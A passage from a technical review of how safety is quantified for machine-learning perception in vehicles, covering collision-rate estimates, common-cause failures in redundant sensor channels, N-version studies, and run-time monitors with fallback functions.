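They also worked in the other direction, from a detector's errors to a collision rate. They tested a lidar-based detector, which finds about 90% of objects, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. It had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors an hour. Multiplying by 0.199 collisions per error gives 2.4 collisions an hour, or a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 25 minutes. They stress that the detector is an academic one and that a real vehicle would combine several sensors.

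The 25-minute MTBF depends heavily on how Oboril and colleagues count errors. If each of the three misses counts as one error, the MTBF rises to 2.3 hours. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about 50 minutes to 11 hours. They acknowledge that the model should account for how long errors last.

The assumption about β is too pessimistic. At five frames a second, the three misses lasted a little over a second on average. A car that is five seconds from a collision and fails to detect the vehicle ahead for one second still has almost four seconds to brake. The assumption of independence may be too optimistic. Heavy spray, for instance, could make a lorry brake while also hiding it from the sensors.

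The exposure figures also have weaknesses. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added, so the data do not fully represent German motorways. The recordings also show human drivers, whereas a self-driving car that keeps a longer distance would spend less time in dangerous situations, and one that often brakes for objects that aren't there might spend more. The error rate comes from Lyft's recordings because no public set of motorway data was large enough, so the calculation combines misses from one environment with traffic from another.

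### Missing errors and missing scenes

More simulation alone would not solve these problems. Piazzoni and colleagues require a vehicle using a perception error model to behave as it would with the real sensors and software. They say that properly validating a model built from real data takes physical tests. Their own model generates no phantom objects. It also relies on labels that nuScenes provides only twice a second, so it could miss gaps of 0.4 seconds, which were long enough to delay emergency braking in the motorway simulations. Running the real detector on simulated images removes the need for an error model, but the detector may make different mistakes on those images than on a real street.

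The sum over situations also omits any situation that nobody has listed. In the six scenarios that Jha and colleagues used, no vehicle followed the test car. A fault that made the car brake hard for no reason could not lead to a rear-end collision, so full braking seemed less dangerous than it would be in traffic.

Such an omission can reverse a comparison. If the analyst in the example of the two detectors had left out the row for crossing pedestrians, the result would have been 2.7 collisions for A and 2.2 for B, making B seem safer. Using exposure figures from motorways, where almost nobody crosses on foot, would have much the same effect.

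## Calculations and measurements of redundant sensing

Most of the fault-injection experiments altered the object list just before it reached the planner, so no other sensor could correct the error. In a real vehicle, a radar may detect a pedestrian the camera missed. Each path from a sensor to a detection is called a channel. Analysts count a second channel as reducing the risk of a missed object because they expect two channels to miss the same object only rarely.

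In a FMECA worksheet, credit for a redundant sensor lowers β, the probability that harm follows an error. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ of encounters, so adding the radar reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as heavy rain. This share is the common-cause fraction, c. (Reliability engineers often call it β as well, but here β keeps its FMECA meaning.) If p is the miss rate of each channel, the probability becomes:

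**P(both miss) = c · p + ((1 − c) · p)²**

With c at 0.05, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 times the figure assuming independence. On ECSS's example scale, with one encounter per mission, the probability rating rises from "extremely remote" to "remote".

The first term accounts for nearly all of the result. Making each channel ten times better therefore reduces the joint probability by a factor of ten, whereas it would fall by a factor of 100 if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel that fails in the same rain hardly reduces it further.

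Redundancy works better against broken hardware than against learned errors. Under ISO 26262, two elements with lower ratings can together reach the highest integrity level. *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025) applies this rule to the computers of a self-driving truck. Two computers run the driving software and compare their results. If the results differ, a third computer runs the software again to identify the faulty one, and the whole process takes at most 3.2 seconds. The comparison cannot detect learned errors, because both copies of the software make them.

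### Inputs that are hard for every channel

Developing the channels separately is the obvious remedy, but they may still fail together. Software engineers tried separate development long before machine learning, with several teams writing programs to the same specification and a voter choosing the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), showed that such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

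Their argument starts from the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), which is the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. For any particular input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arrive in use, this gives:

**P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ**

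The first term is the product an analyst would get by assuming independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

If two pedestrian detectors each miss nobody in clear air and one pedestrian in ten in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog, each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, as before. Even if their misses are independent within the fog, both detectors miss in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of encounters, 100 times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their misses were independent overall. The shared fog causes this increase, even though the two development teams shared nothing.

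Adding channels reduces failures less than the independence formula predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if failures were independent, but they need 17 with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs. Voting can increase the failure rate on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programs would get an input wrong, a majority vote of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

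Networks can have difficulty with the same inputs for several reasons. Two networks trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training data, such as a lack of snow scenes. If the labellers overlooked pedestrians behind parked cars, both networks learn to treat such pedestrians as background. Networks with similar architectures may also lose the same small, distant objects when they reduce the resolution of the image.

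Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions that engineers deliberately develop by different methods, so that each version has its own difficulty function:

**P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) · (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B**

This fits a camera and a radar better, since conditions that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose that the camera misses one pedestrian in ten in fog, the radar misses one in ten beside metal barriers, and each condition occurs in 1% of encounters. If fog and barriers are independent, the joint miss rate is 10⁻⁶. If a tenth of the foggy encounters are beside a barrier, the rate is 10⁻⁵. If fog and barriers never coincide, the rate is zero.

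Engineers seldom know enough to claim a negative covariance. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review, found no way to justify one in a real application. It also explains that using different physical principles reduces the correlation between failures of the sensors themselves, but each channel also has software that interprets the data, and the developers of both channels may find the same situations hard.

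### Measured overlap between neural networks

Several experiments have measured how often separately built versions of a component make the same errors. An N-version ML system combines the results from N different models that do the same task, or from one model that processes N different inputs.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, drove a car through a simulated town and ran seven object detectors on images from its cameras. For every pair of detectors, they measured the share of objects that both got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. Their count of errors includes both missed objects and false detections. Adding the two shares gives the combined error rate of the pair, and from that follows the largest overlap that independence would allow:

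| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The two detectors from the same family share errors almost four times as often as independent detectors would. Even FCOS and SSD, the pair with the least overlap, share errors nearly twice as often as independent detectors would.

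Using different networks helped more than using extra cameras. With one network and one camera, 19.4% of results were wrong. With five cameras mounted within 1.2 metres of each other and feeding the same network, all five results were wrong in 9.7% of cases. With five different networks on a single camera, all five were wrong in 4.4% of cases.

These detectors make errors far too often for a safety-critical system, and rarer errors may overlap differently. The percentages also slightly overstate the benefit of redundancy. If one detector reports an object that isn't there and another does not, Nagao and Machida count the error as covered, although a real system could not tell which detector was right.

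An earlier study expressed the overlap as a correlation. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to recognise letters, digits and small photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights, and even the most different networks had errors with a correlation of nearly 0.6. For two channels with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ:

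**P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)**

If each channel misses with probability p = 0.001 and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.6, both would miss in 6 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, so the second channel would remove only 40% of the misses. For rare misses, ρ nearly equals the common-cause fraction. For the joint miss rate to stay within twice the rate for independent channels, ρ could be at most about 0.001.

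Gottschalk and colleagues tried to remove the correlation between networks' errors by penalising the networks during training for making the same errors. They could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. They also imitated different sensors by giving each network a different two-dimensional projection of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match the performance of independent channels. The result is weak evidence about cameras and radars, which differ from each other much more than two views of a digit do.

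### Redundant programs

Experiments with ordinary software show rare errors more clearly, because researchers can run a program a million times. In the best-known experiment, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, but a majority vote among three programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program.

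In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ML counterpart would be a labelling rule that leaves unclear whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian.

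Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, a group of three failed 131 times on average, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at these rates, a group of three would have failed less than once on average.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected from independent failures that voting achieves. A similar calculation from the average failure counts of Ron and colleagues gives about 66%, but the remaining failure rate is hundreds of times what it would be if failures were independent. For a safety calculation, that remaining rate matters more than the share of the gain.

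Buying the versions from different companies may not remove the overlap. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), language-model developers train on overlapping public data, and one study found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If the same is true of perception networks, improving both channels could lower each channel's error rate while raising the common-cause fraction.

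### Voting and fusion

The benefit also depends on how the system combines its channels. A rule that accepts an object if either channel reports it (OR) reduces misses but adds up the false alarms. Requiring both channels to agree (AND) does the reverse. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error, at the price of a third channel. The following figures assume that each channel misses one object in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one of 1,000 empty scenes:

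| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, 5% common cause | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Either of two (OR) | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Both of two (AND) | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Two of three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

A system that brakes only when camera and radar agree misses more pedestrians than either sensor alone. An analyst who sees two sensors on a block diagram has to find out how their outputs are combined before giving any credit for redundancy.

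Nagao and Machida's results show that a simple vote can lose much of the potential benefit of combining networks. For 95.6% of objects, at least one of their five networks was right, but the voting rules could not determine which one. Nagao and Machida scored each combination from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false detections. The best single network scored 0.588, and four networks scored 0.609 when at least two had to agree. Five networks that all had to agree scored 0.410, lower than any of the five alone.

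All channels share the component that combines their outputs, whatever rule it applies. If fusion software drops a correctly detected pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters, that adds 10⁻⁵ to the miss rate, ten times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the miss rates of two independent channels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of camera, lidar and radar faults, describes several ways errors can get past fusion. Redundancy works reasonably well when low sun blinds the camera but the radar still measures distance. It works less well when software freezes or delays data before fusion, because the system then combines measurements from different moments. Faults can also occur together, such as bad weather and a sensor that has shifted out of position. The result may look like ordinary clutter, so a check designed for single faults can miss it.

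### Testing the channels separately

Redundancy is attractive to developers partly because it promises to reduce testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than human drivers in Germany. Under their most favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label.

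If two channels are independent, developers can test each against a much looser limit. They need about 3 million encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a complete system misses fewer than one object in a million. They need only about 3,700 per channel to show that each of two channels misses fewer than one in 1,000, even at the stricter confidence level that Gottschalk and colleagues require for separate tests.

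*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In its worked example, a camera, a lidar and a radar trigger braking if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. The estimated miss rates, which allow for the small sample, are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the probability that the vote fails is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. According to the paper, a test of the complete system would need about 100 times as much data to support the same figure.

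The example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* assumes as a first step that sensors fail independently, and the full method analyzes dependence separately. That analysis matters because the failure probability rises tenfold if one encounter in 10,000 makes two sensors fail together. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) allows for dependence between sensor errors. It names low sun, gusts of rain and poorly reflecting objects as causes of linked errors. Its example target is less than one safety-relevant error in 10⁸ hours, which would take about 300 million hours of error-free driving to demonstrate directly. From a case study with synthetic data, the paper concludes that testing becomes feasible for a majority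 vote among redundant sensors, provided that their errors are only weakly dependent.

A rough calculation shows how weak the dependence has to be. Suppose that three sensors each make λ errors an hour, that each error lasts for a time τ, and that the system fails when two errors overlap. If the errors are independent:

**failure rate ≈ 6 · λ² · τ**

With errors that last one second, the system would meet the target if each sensor made one error in about 400 hours, which is easy enough to test. But if 1% of the errors affected all three sensors at once, the failure rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 2,500 times the target. To meet the target, the sensors could share no more than about one error in 250,000. A few thousand hours of driving would be too few to measure so small a fraction, so the shorter test relies on the sensors rarely sharing errors but cannot check that they do.

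Developers can keep part of the saving by testing the sensors separately in each condition they suspect of causing shared misses. They can then combine the miss rates in a Bayesian network, as in the earlier rain example. This accounts only for the shared causes they have thought of.

### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives a full calculation from classification errors to a hazard rate for a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper sets the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, on the grounds that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

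1. **One channel.** A camera and its software miss an obstacle with a probability of 0.04. Gleirscher and colleagues chose this value as an example, and judge from published results that no present channel gets below 0.02.
2. **One module.** Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
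3. **Three modules.** The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. All three miss with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹.
4. **The hazard rate.** Obstacles or degraded images occur twice in 24 hours, which gives 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is about 300 times better than the tolerable rate. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone could be sufficient.

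The calculation multiplies together six miss probabilities of 0.04, one for each channel, so the result depends almost entirely on the channels missing obstacles independently. At two obstacles a day, the tolerable hazard rate allows about 1.2 misses per million obstacles, while each channel misses 40,000 per million. All six channels could therefore share no more than about one in 33,000 of each channel's misses. If they shared one in 100, the hazard rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the tolerable rate.

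Gleirscher and colleagues take two steps to support independence. The first deals with bad weather, which they accept as an unavoidable common cause. A camera can recognise dense fog because successive images look identical and show no clear shapes. The channel then reports a failure, and the train makes an emergency stop. This is a sensible defence against conditions that blind the cameras completely, but light haze or dusk may be more dangerous, because the images still contain shapes but an obstacle has too little contrast to stand out.

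The second step tests whether two channels evaluate images in a similar way. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically dependent. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

The test could reveal that two channels rely on the same features, but it does not establish that their misses are independent. A channel that uses edges and one that uses colour may both miss a dark object at night. Eckhardt and Lee's result also applies here, since channels that fail independently on each image still fail together more often if some images are harder than others. Finding no dependence in a limited sample is also far from showing that fewer than one miss in 33,000 is shared.

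Redundancy also increases false alarms, because any of the six channels can stop the train by reporting an obstacle. If each channel raised an independent false alarm once every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours. The calculation for missed obstacles does not include these false alarms, so it does not show whether a railway could operate the system.

The railway standard EN 50129 would not allow the multiplication in any case because, as Gleirscher and colleagues explain, it gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. They propose using UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products, which lets analysts include the errors that remain in a trained network.

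### Mobileye's two separate systems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, applies the multiplication argument to cars. In many vehicles, cameras, radars and lidars each contribute part of a single picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* instead describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each detects everything needed to drive the car without the other. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, and expects the combination to go much longer between failures.

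Suppose that each of two subsystems fails once in 10,000 hours, for one second at a time (invented figures). If the failures are independent, both subsystems fail together about once in 180 billion hours. If they share 1% of their failures, the interval falls to about a million hours. That would still be a considerable achievement, 100 times longer than for one subsystem alone, but it is 180,000 times shorter than if the failures were independent.

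The design has advantages over six cameras on a train. Darkness hardly affects radar and lidar, and a white lorry against a bright sky still reflects their signals, though it may confuse a camera. By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, such differences should reduce the covariance. Keeping two complete pictures of the surroundings also prevents a single early fusion step from corrupting both.

Some causes of error still affect both the camera and the lidar. A parked van hides a pedestrian behind it from both, and heavy spray can degrade both. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, the company filters each picture of the surroundings separately through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, its set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. Running the rules twice protects against a fault in one run, but not against a mistaken assumption in the rules, such as how hard the car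 in front can brake.

As evidence that its two sensing subsystems are independent, Mobileye points to two separate development fleets, one that drives with cameras alone and one with radar and lidar alone. Engineers can use these fleets to show that each subsystem works without the other and to measure how often each one fails. But no car in either fleet runs both subsystems, so the fleets cannot be used to measure how often both would fail in the same place at the same moment. To measure that, engineers have to run both subsystems in one car and count the objects that both miss.

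## Studies of safety envelopes, monitors and fallback functions

A monitor should have an easier task than a second sensing channel, because it only has to recognise that something is going wrong, while the second channel has to repeat the first channel's whole job. In many designs, a machine-learning (ML) component controls a vehicle as long as the vehicle stays inside a safety envelope, such as the area between the edges of a taxiway. If the vehicle is about to leave the envelope, a monitor rejects the component's output and a fallback function, which may simply apply the brakes, takes over.

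Engineers who favour this design argue that the ML component no longer has to be trustworthy, because simpler parts keep its errors from doing harm. How far that is true depends mainly on the share of dangerous errors that the monitor catches in time, and few experiments have measured that share.

### Trusted parts around an untrusted one

Run-time assurance is also called the Simplex architecture or doer/checker. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, sets out its usual form, which Cima and colleagues summarise. A "complex function" controls the aircraft. A safety monitor watches it and can operate a switch that puts a recovery function in control. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must be "pedigreed", meaning rigorously developed and verified, but the complex function need not be. The complex function can even be a human pilot, as in one of the standard's examples,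 where the other parts keep the aircraft from flying into the ground.

Monitors and fallback functions are attractive because the strictest requirements apply only to the simple parts of the system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that aircraft guidelines allow a level A system to consist of a level C operating channel and a level A monitor. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) also mentions the hope that manufacturers could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. EASA does not recognise the ASTM standard as a means of compliance and currently allows no reduction in assurance level for ML.

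### How much risk a monitor removes

Suppose that an ML component makes λ dangerous errors an hour, that the monitor catches a share c of them in time (its coverage), and that the fallback fails with probability q each time the system needs it. If every other error leads to harm, the rate of harmful events is:

**rate = λ · (1 − c) + λ · c · q**

The first term counts the errors the monitor misses, and the second counts those it catches but the fallback mishandles. In the table, λ is 10⁻³ per hour.

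| Monitor and fallback | Missed errors | Failed fallbacks | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% caught, fallback fails once in 1,000 uses | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same monitor, fallback ten times better | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.9% caught, original fallback | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% caught, original fallback | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the first row, missed errors make up about 91% of the remaining risk, so a better fallback hardly helps.

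False alarms add to the risk because each one uses the fallback unnecessarily. A rate of φ false alarms an hour adds φ · q harmful events an hour. One false alarm every 100 hours adds 10⁻⁵ per hour, which nearly doubles the total in the first row. At about one false alarm an hour, the system would be as dangerous as it was without the monitor. A more sensitive monitor usually raises more false alarms. In this example, going from 99% to 99.9% coverage is worthwhile only if it adds less than one false alarm about every 110 hours.

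The formula also assumes that the fallback works equally well whatever the reason for the alarm. If fog causes most of the errors, it may hinder the fallback too. If the fallback fails after one in ten genuine alarms, the total in the first row rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, most of it from fallback failures.

### A monitor that may be perfect

A monitor's coverage, the share of errors it catches, is hard to establish because it takes many errors to distinguish a monitor that misses 1% of them from one that misses 3%. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the coverage figure by asking how likely the simple channel is to have any dangerous fault.

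Their work goes back to the assessment in the early 1990s of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

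Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby prove that:

**P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A · p_B**

Analysts cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two channels to find the probability that both fail, because the same demands may be hard for both. Here they can multiply the probability that channel A fails by the probability that channel B is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed property of B, so learning that B has a fault does not change the probability that A will fail on a given demand. The resulting bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

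Assessors still have to estimate both probabilities, and a mistake in the safety requirements could spoil both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault makes the whole system certain to fail:

**P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B**

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻² for the chance that the simple one is imperfect, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C, so even if the simple channel were certain to be perfect, the total would only be halved.

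They also describe a method that does not need the two estimates to be independent, because the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 10⁸ demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but dependence between the assessors' beliefs about the two channels remains a difficulty.

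For a monitored system, the failure rate of the operating function replaces p_A. If that rate is 10⁻³ per hour and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁶ per hour, plus a term for any sensors that the two share. This bound averages over two possibilities. Most likely the monitor misses nothing, but if it has a fault, every aircraft of that type has the same fault, and the rate of harm could be as high as 10⁻³ per hour throughout the fleet.

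Perfection also refers only to the property that the monitor checks. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, as its designers had specified. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' displays for a while as they tried to recover. How well a property indicates danger varies between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, which proofs about the monitor's software cannot establish.

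Attempts to suppress false alarms can disable a good monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring the distribution of fuel between the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

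The result is therefore useful only for ML functions where engineers could plausibly claim that the monitoring software is perfect. They could make that claim for simple software that checks from position data whether an aircraft is within 8 metres of a centreline, but not for software that checks whether there is a pedestrian ahead.

### Taxiing with a badly trained network

Cofer, of the aerospace company Collins, describes a demonstration of the favourable case. A neural network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering follows the estimate. Three monitors work out the same distance by other means:

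- The preferred one uses satellite velocity measurements.
- A conventional image-processing program finds the centreline by its edges and pattern. It takes over if there is no satellite signal or if the satellite estimate has become less accurate.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it if both of the others are unavailable.

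Other software selects the monitor with the highest confidence and decides what to do. The engineers generated this software from formal specifications, together with a proof that it is correct.

The system can slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A further check compares the camera images with the training data, but the system uses it only to help the aircraft resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

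The team deliberately trained the network badly to produce dangerous behaviour. In one run it was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and in another it was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitor intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise found that a run-time check on the network made the aircraft safer in their Markov model of taxiing.

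These demonstrations show that the architecture can contain a bad network's errors, but a few runs cannot establish how often it would. The errors were also relatively easy to detect, because the light that misled the network does not affect satellite navigation. Cofer asks in the presentation whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, where the danger is a wrong position and other instruments measure position.

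### Checking what a car perceives

A car has no instrument that measures whether its list of nearby objects is right, so *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines two simple checks. The first divides the surroundings into cells half a metre wide, marks those in which a lidar measures an obstacle, and compares them with the object list. The second follows each object's movement and raises an alarm if the movement is physically implausible, for example if the object accelerates at more than 7 metres per second squared.

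One study altered some of the positions and speeds in correct object lists from a driving simulator and counted how many of these errors its monitor found. It considers errors of about 1 metre in position or 3 metres per second in speed to be typical of those that endanger people. The monitor found more than 90% of position errors above 0.7 metres and did about as well with brief speed errors above 2 metres per second. Lasting speed errors had to exceed 6 metres per second, because a constant error does not show up as sudden acceleration. The monitor may therefore never detect a lasting overestimate of 4 metres per second in the speed of the vehicle ahead.

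At a simulated intersection and on real lidar data, the lidar check found no more than about 90% of position errors, however large the errors were, because other objects hid some of the affected objects. The figures cover only objects on the list; the team had studied missed and phantom objects in earlier work. Buerkle and colleagues concede that a monitor simpler than the system it checks can detect only some of that system's errors.

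The movement check raised false alarms at a rate below 5 in 1,000. If this rate applies to each object at each update, a car that follows 30 objects and updates its list ten times a second could have up to 1.5 false alarms a second, too often for an emergency stop to be a sensible response. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that the planner make worst-case assumptions about the doubtful position or speed instead. They also found that the monitor is light enough to run on a processor suitable for safety certification.

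Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that enforces a formal rule on a pedestrian detector. The detector must report every pedestrian in a zone reaching 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated scenes, so its true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% of such scenes, at 95% confidence. Another 100 scenes had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of them, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). With only 31 failures, the monitor's long-run miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

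One of the 29 violations the monitor caught was plainly dangerous. Low sun blinded the camera, the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian on the list had disappeared without leaving the zone. In another, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement and the detector's confidence dropped for three frames, which broke the rule but may not have endangered anyone. The 93.5% is therefore the share of rule violations that the monitor caught, and the share of dangerous errors it caught could be higher or lower.

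In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that forbids such errors. But a monitor can enforce the rule only if it has a correct identification of the pedestrian, which the detector failed to provide in these cases.

Monitors that look for low confidence have a related weakness. As *TRIM* (2026) points out, a detector that misses an object may report no candidate at all, so there is no confidence score to check.

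The least encouraging figures come from a study of aircraft landing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in camera images and added monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach path the designers specified. Another checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and randomness are within the range found in nearly all the training images.

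Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2% of images. With both of these monitors, errors on 12.7% of images still got through, so the monitors stopped about 37% of the errors. Their availability cost, the researchers' measure of correct outputs that a monitor wrongly rejects, was 0.275. Depending on how one reads this measure, the monitors blocked three or four correct outputs for every error they stopped, and 18% to 20% of the outputs they accepted were still wrong. Discarding images at random would have left that share at about 20.2%, which is almost as low.

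The position check is supposed to reject every image from outside the approach path, whether or not the network gets it right. But both checks look for unusual conditions, so they can reject images the network gets right and miss its errors on ordinary ones. Dario and colleagues describe a third kind of monitor that looks for errors more directly, by comparing the network's internal signals with those that accompany correct answers.

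### From the alarm to a safe state

An alarm also has to come early enough. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports on monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task. In one group of simulated tasks, a monitor that kept learning gave an early alarm in 48% of failed attempts, compared with 39% for one that did not. An alarm counted as early if it came before the time of the fastest successful attempt, which may still be too late to rescue the task. The learning monitor usually raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful attempts, but in 19% to 37% when conditions drifted in several ways at once.

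*RESCUE* (2026) judges robot monitors by what happens after the alarm. It compared real monitors with random alarms raised equally often, and the real monitors led to better outcomes in only five of 15 comparisons. Even those five are weak evidence for the monitors, because a decoy that deliberately inverted a sensible warning sign also beat random alarms in all four test settings. Changing the robot's response to the same alarm could improve the outcome, though not always by enough to make the monitor worth having. A test that counts only correct alarms therefore cannot supply the c in the formula. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor.

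Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of response. The system can go into a minimal risk condition (such as a standstill), switch to a backup that keeps the function running, or carry on more cautiously by slowing down and leaving a larger gap. Bringing a vehicle to a minimal risk condition can be difficult, and in at least one road accident the manoeuvre made a pedestrian's injuries worse.

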